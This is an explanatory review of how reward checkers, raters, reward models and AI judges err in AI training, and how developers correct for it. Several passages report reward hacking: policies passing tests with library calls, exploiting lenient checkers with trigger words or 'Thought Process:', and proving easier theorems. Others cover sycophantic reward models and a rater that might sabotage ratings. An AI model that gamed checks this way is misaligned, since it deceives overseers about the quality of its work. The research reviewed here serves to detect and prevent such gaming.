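The most direct remedy is to use a label closer to the target, such as an index of health instead of medical cost, or patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. This helps only if the new label depends less on an overseer's habits than the old one.

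In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without raters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the final answer with an answer key, runs the code against a set of tests, or passes a proof to a proof checker such as Lean. A confident tone doesn't raise the reward. The method only works for tasks whose results a program can check, so it can't replace ratings of, say, advice to someone who is grieving.

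A test suite still covers only what its author thought to check. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write their own kernels, which are low-level programs for graphics chips. Some models passed the tests by calling ready-made PyTorch library functions instead.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A simple checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different, and four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the key. Tests for code mostly err by accepting wrong answers. An automated attacker found an incorrect repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Having an AI model write more tests can cause the opposite error. In *Auditing Reward Hackability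 in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 61.9% of the AI-written repair tests rejected the correct solution.

A proof that Lean accepts establishes the formal statement, but someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants. The checks flagged 4,833 possible faults and proved 398 of them. One translation left out the half of the problem that asked when the two sides of an inequality are equal. Another common fault is subtraction in Lean's natural numbers, where 2 − 3 is 0. With faults like these, a model can earn the reward with a valid proof of an easier or different theorem.

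### How much checker errors matter

Random errors do limited damage. If a checker wrongly rejects a share m of correct answers and wrongly accepts a share f of incorrect ones, the average rewards differ by

J = (1 − m) − f

Correct answers earn more reward on average than incorrect ones as long as J is positive. Experiments in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) confirm that learning changes direction at J = 0. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the flips.

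Errors that the policy can learn to trigger are more dangerous. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and made the checker accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it but still mostly did the arithmetic. The policy trained with "python" wrote imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly", 0.6% for "python" and 85.6% for a correct checker. Accuracy can collapse like this even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so the checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of the outcome.

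Egashira and colleagues planted these errors, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied ones that already existed. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a newer, stricter set of about a hundred per task. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, and about half of the programs that passed them but failed the stricter tests were truly wrong. But on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and they didn't become more common over 400 training steps. The model apparently never learned to exploit the gaps in the tests, though a larger model or one trained for longer might.

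Developers can also audit some of the rewarded answers. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audited answers reversed this. A higher benchmark score alone doesn't show that the reward is sound. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test problems before, and the gain largely vanished on newer ones.

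### Raters with an AI assistant

If no program can check an answer, developers can make it easier for people to check it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI model that could search the web also judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was measured as the share of those verdicts that agreed.

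| Who judged the sentences | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority of the raters | 80.6% |
| AI model | 87.7% |
| AI model, with raters judging the 280 sentences where it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters shown the AI model's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority of raters 71.3%. The combination worked because the model's confidence indicated where it was likely to be wrong, and people made fewer errors on those sentences.

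Showing raters only the evidence helped when the AI model's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, and did worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong.

As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping. Unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain some of the gain in the last row of the table, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. The correct answers came from more careful human raters, so the study can't detect mistakes those raters shared.

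### Dividing by the detection rate

Sometimes a developer can't replace the label but knows roughly how many cases the overseer misses. If the overseer records no false positives, then

true rate = recorded rate / detection rate

This gives the correct rate of 10% in both imaginary districts, North (4% / 40%) and South (1% / 10%). The detection rates have to come from outside the arrest file, for example from a survey. The table shows what happens if they are off by five percentage points.

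| District | Assumed detection rate too low | Correct detection rate | Assumed detection rate too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 11.4% | 10% | 8.9% |
| South | 20% | 10% | 6.7% |

Halving the assumed detection rate doubles the estimate. The same five-point error therefore distorts the estimate much more in South, where police miss most offenders and the correction matters most. A related correction filters police data by the chance of a patrol, and it has the advantage that the department can know where it sent its officers.

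### Modeling how the label arose

A more flexible approach is to include the unknown true outcome in the statistical model. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) takes this approach. One layer of the model predicts each person's true outcome from the features, and another describes how that outcome leads to the recorded label. Where the data can't determine a parameter, the researchers supply a prior, which specifies how plausible each value is. Any uncertainty in the prior carries through to the predictions.

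The researchers tried this on diabetes. By one estimate, 16% of insured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 29% of those without insurance. The model assigns each person a hidden severity. People above one threshold have the disease, but they are diagnosed only above a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for the uninsured. They set these thresholds to match the published estimates and trained the model on diagnoses alone.

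In data that included blood tests, the predicted risks closely matched the actual rates in both groups. Ordinary models had underestimated the risk, especially for uninsured people. Accuracy on yes-or-no predictions rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%, so the main benefit is for decisions that use the risk itself, such as whom to screen. The conditions were favorable because the published estimates covered nearly the same years as the data.

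Crime is a harder case. In a simulation based on the one by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, α is the effect of heavy policing on arrests, γ is the effect of offending on arrests, and β is the link between heavy policing and offending. The arrest data determine only the sum α + β × γ, not its parts. If the sum and γ are both 0.4, then α = 0.4 with β = 0 fits the arrest data as well as α = 0.32 with β = 0.2.

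With priors centered on the true values of β and γ, the model predicted offending about as well as one trained on offending itself. With the wrong β, its errors again varied with how heavily police patrolled. Mikhaeil and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure these values for real crime, and recommend varying the assumptions to see how much the predictions change. If plausible assumptions give very different predictions, the arrest data can't support a decision.

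### When the decision changes the outcome

Detection rates can also depend on the decision the model is supposed to inform. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed data from the care program whose risk score predicted medical cost. Among patients outside the program, cost wrongly indicated medical need in 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Inside the program, the figures were 64% and 13%. If half the patients in each group needed care, the cost label would mark 49% of those outside the program as needing it and about 76% of those inside. The difference may be due to closer supervision adding to enrolled patients' costs, although the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

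Their method uses separate error rates for each decision. Given the chance of a positive label under one decision, the chance of a truly positive outcome is

(chance of a positive label − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − miss rate)

The method builds this correction into training. It also gives more weight to people who received a decision that was unusual for someone like them, so that the group that received each decision resembles the whole population.

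Developers can estimate unknown error rates from cases whose outcome is certain. For example, the false-positive rate is the share of positive labels among patients known to be healthy. The method assumes that everyone who receives the same decision has the same error rates, which would not hold for North and South. It also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and that people of every kind had some chance of each decision.

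The researchers tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table shows accuracy for three patterns of label error.

| Model | 40% of positives missed | 20% of each class mislabeled | 40% of negatives mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores label errors and the decision | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
| Accounts only for the decision | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| New method, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
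| New method, correct error rates | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The correction helps most when the errors mainly go in one direction. When they are symmetric, the model without the correction does better, because such errors don't change which answer is more likely. A developer therefore needs a reason to think the errors are lopsided before correcting them.

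### Removing a bias from a finished reward model

It is harder to use a detection rate to correct for rater habits, because nobody knows the true quality of most answers. Fein and colleagues instead tried to remove biases from the five reward models they had tested, without retraining them.

Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists for long answers and for short ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that tracks length. They then removed that direction from every answer:

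new h = h − (p · h) × p

The reward model scores what is left. This works if the bias lies mostly along one direction and the signs of quality do not.

The repair reduced biases involving length, hedging and, for three of the models, the position of an answer. Before the repair, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When a reward model chose the best of 64 answers to a math problem, the repair for length raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%, but average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Several newer reward models penalized correct answers for being long, probably because their developers had overcorrected for the older bias toward long answers.

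The repair failed for agreement with the user. On questions they could otherwise get right, the reward models favored a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement also made them favor agreement less when the user was right.

### Giving some preference pairs less weight

Developers can also intervene while they train the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added edited pairs to the training data, whereas Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits to decide how much each original pair should count. Simple rules remove surface features, such as formatting or wordiness, from the preferred answer. If its lead over the rejected answer changes a lot, the reward model was relying on those features, and the pair gets less weight:

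weight = 1 − sensitivity, but never less than 0.1

Sensitivity is the average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the edited answer loses. If the lead shrinks from 1.2 to 0.9 points, the weight is 0.7.

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The weights have to be recalculated during training. When the researchers calculated them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, because the model had not yet learned the shortcuts it would later use.

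The larger model's overall score on RewardBench2 rose by only 0.1 points, so the improvement isn't general. The method also depends on the edits leaving the useful content intact, and it doesn't edit the rejected answers. Liu and colleagues did not train a chatbot against the improved reward models.

### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

That last omission matters if *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is right that removing one unwanted feature from a reward can push the policy toward others. Length, confidence and flattery are related to one another and to quality, so a policy that can no longer raise its score with length may raise it with confidence. Lamparth and Fein also worked on the repair described above.

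Researchers trained a small Llama model against a strong reward model and subtracted points for length. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from an average of 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

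This is good evidence that a correction can do harm that a check of length would miss. It is weaker evidence that the policy replaced length with confidence, because the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy, and leaving out hedges also shortens an answer. The experiment used one policy and one reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues also give a more general mathematical result. Ordinary tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers, but a trained policy may produce answers that are rare in that set. They construct four cases in which every measurement on the fixed set is identical, including the true quality of the answers. After training, two of the policies improve, though one of them gains a new bias. The other two get worse, one because of a new bias and the other because the correction went too far. Only the starting policy differs between the cases, so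 no score calculated from the fixed set could predict the outcome.

They surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to show that one bias had disappeared without another growing. They also retested two corrections. The older one, for length, nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward on one test, but it lowered accuracy by 3.6 points when one reward model used it to choose answers to math problems. The other, by Fein and colleagues, improved results for four of the five reward models but not the fifth.

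They recommend that developers use the corrected reward to train a policy or choose among its answers, starting from at least two different models. Developers should then compare the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers with those produced under the original reward. The proposed penalty for agreement would need the same test. Such tests can miss a new bias in a feature that nobody measures, and they still require an independent way to judge whether answers are correct.

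### AI judges as overseers

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, sometimes with a rubric (a list of criteria). An AI judge doesn't get tired or start skimming after many answers, and it can search for evidence on every claim. This may partly explain why the AI model at Google DeepMind beat individual raters.

AI judges also make mistakes that people wouldn't. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges mostly err by accepting answers they should reject. On one mathematics test, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Some judges accept an answer that consists only of a colon. When researchers trained a policy against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training judges to reject known tricks reduced false acceptances from an average of 655 per run to 42.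 But a new search found other phrases that the improved judges accepted between about 9% and 31% of the time.

The evidence on whether judges favor their own style is mixed. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 for some models. Zhang describes three studies of judges evaluating their own work. Mahbub and Feng found that judges favored their own answers less after edits disguised who had written them, but the preference returned when they removed more stylistic differences. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged actions more leniently when the conversation's layout presented those actions as their own, but not when a sentence merely said so. Guey and Bougault found no such preference when models judged checked revisions of their own drafts.

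A developer could use a judge from a different company, but different models often make the same mistakes. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. A majority vote among them can therefore preserve a shared mistake, as it can among annotators who share a prejudice.

A better judge also can't fix a poor rubric. In an experiment on medical answers, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers didn't meet. A strong judge didn't have this problem, and the trained model learned to satisfy the rubric. But when other judges compared its answers with the original model's without using the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts.

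Jain and colleagues argue that people should remain involved because human values change and because a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. A statistical result cited by Zhang also supports keeping people involved. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of correct labels needed. A developer who uses an older judge to evaluate a stronger model will therefore still need many labels from a more reliable source.
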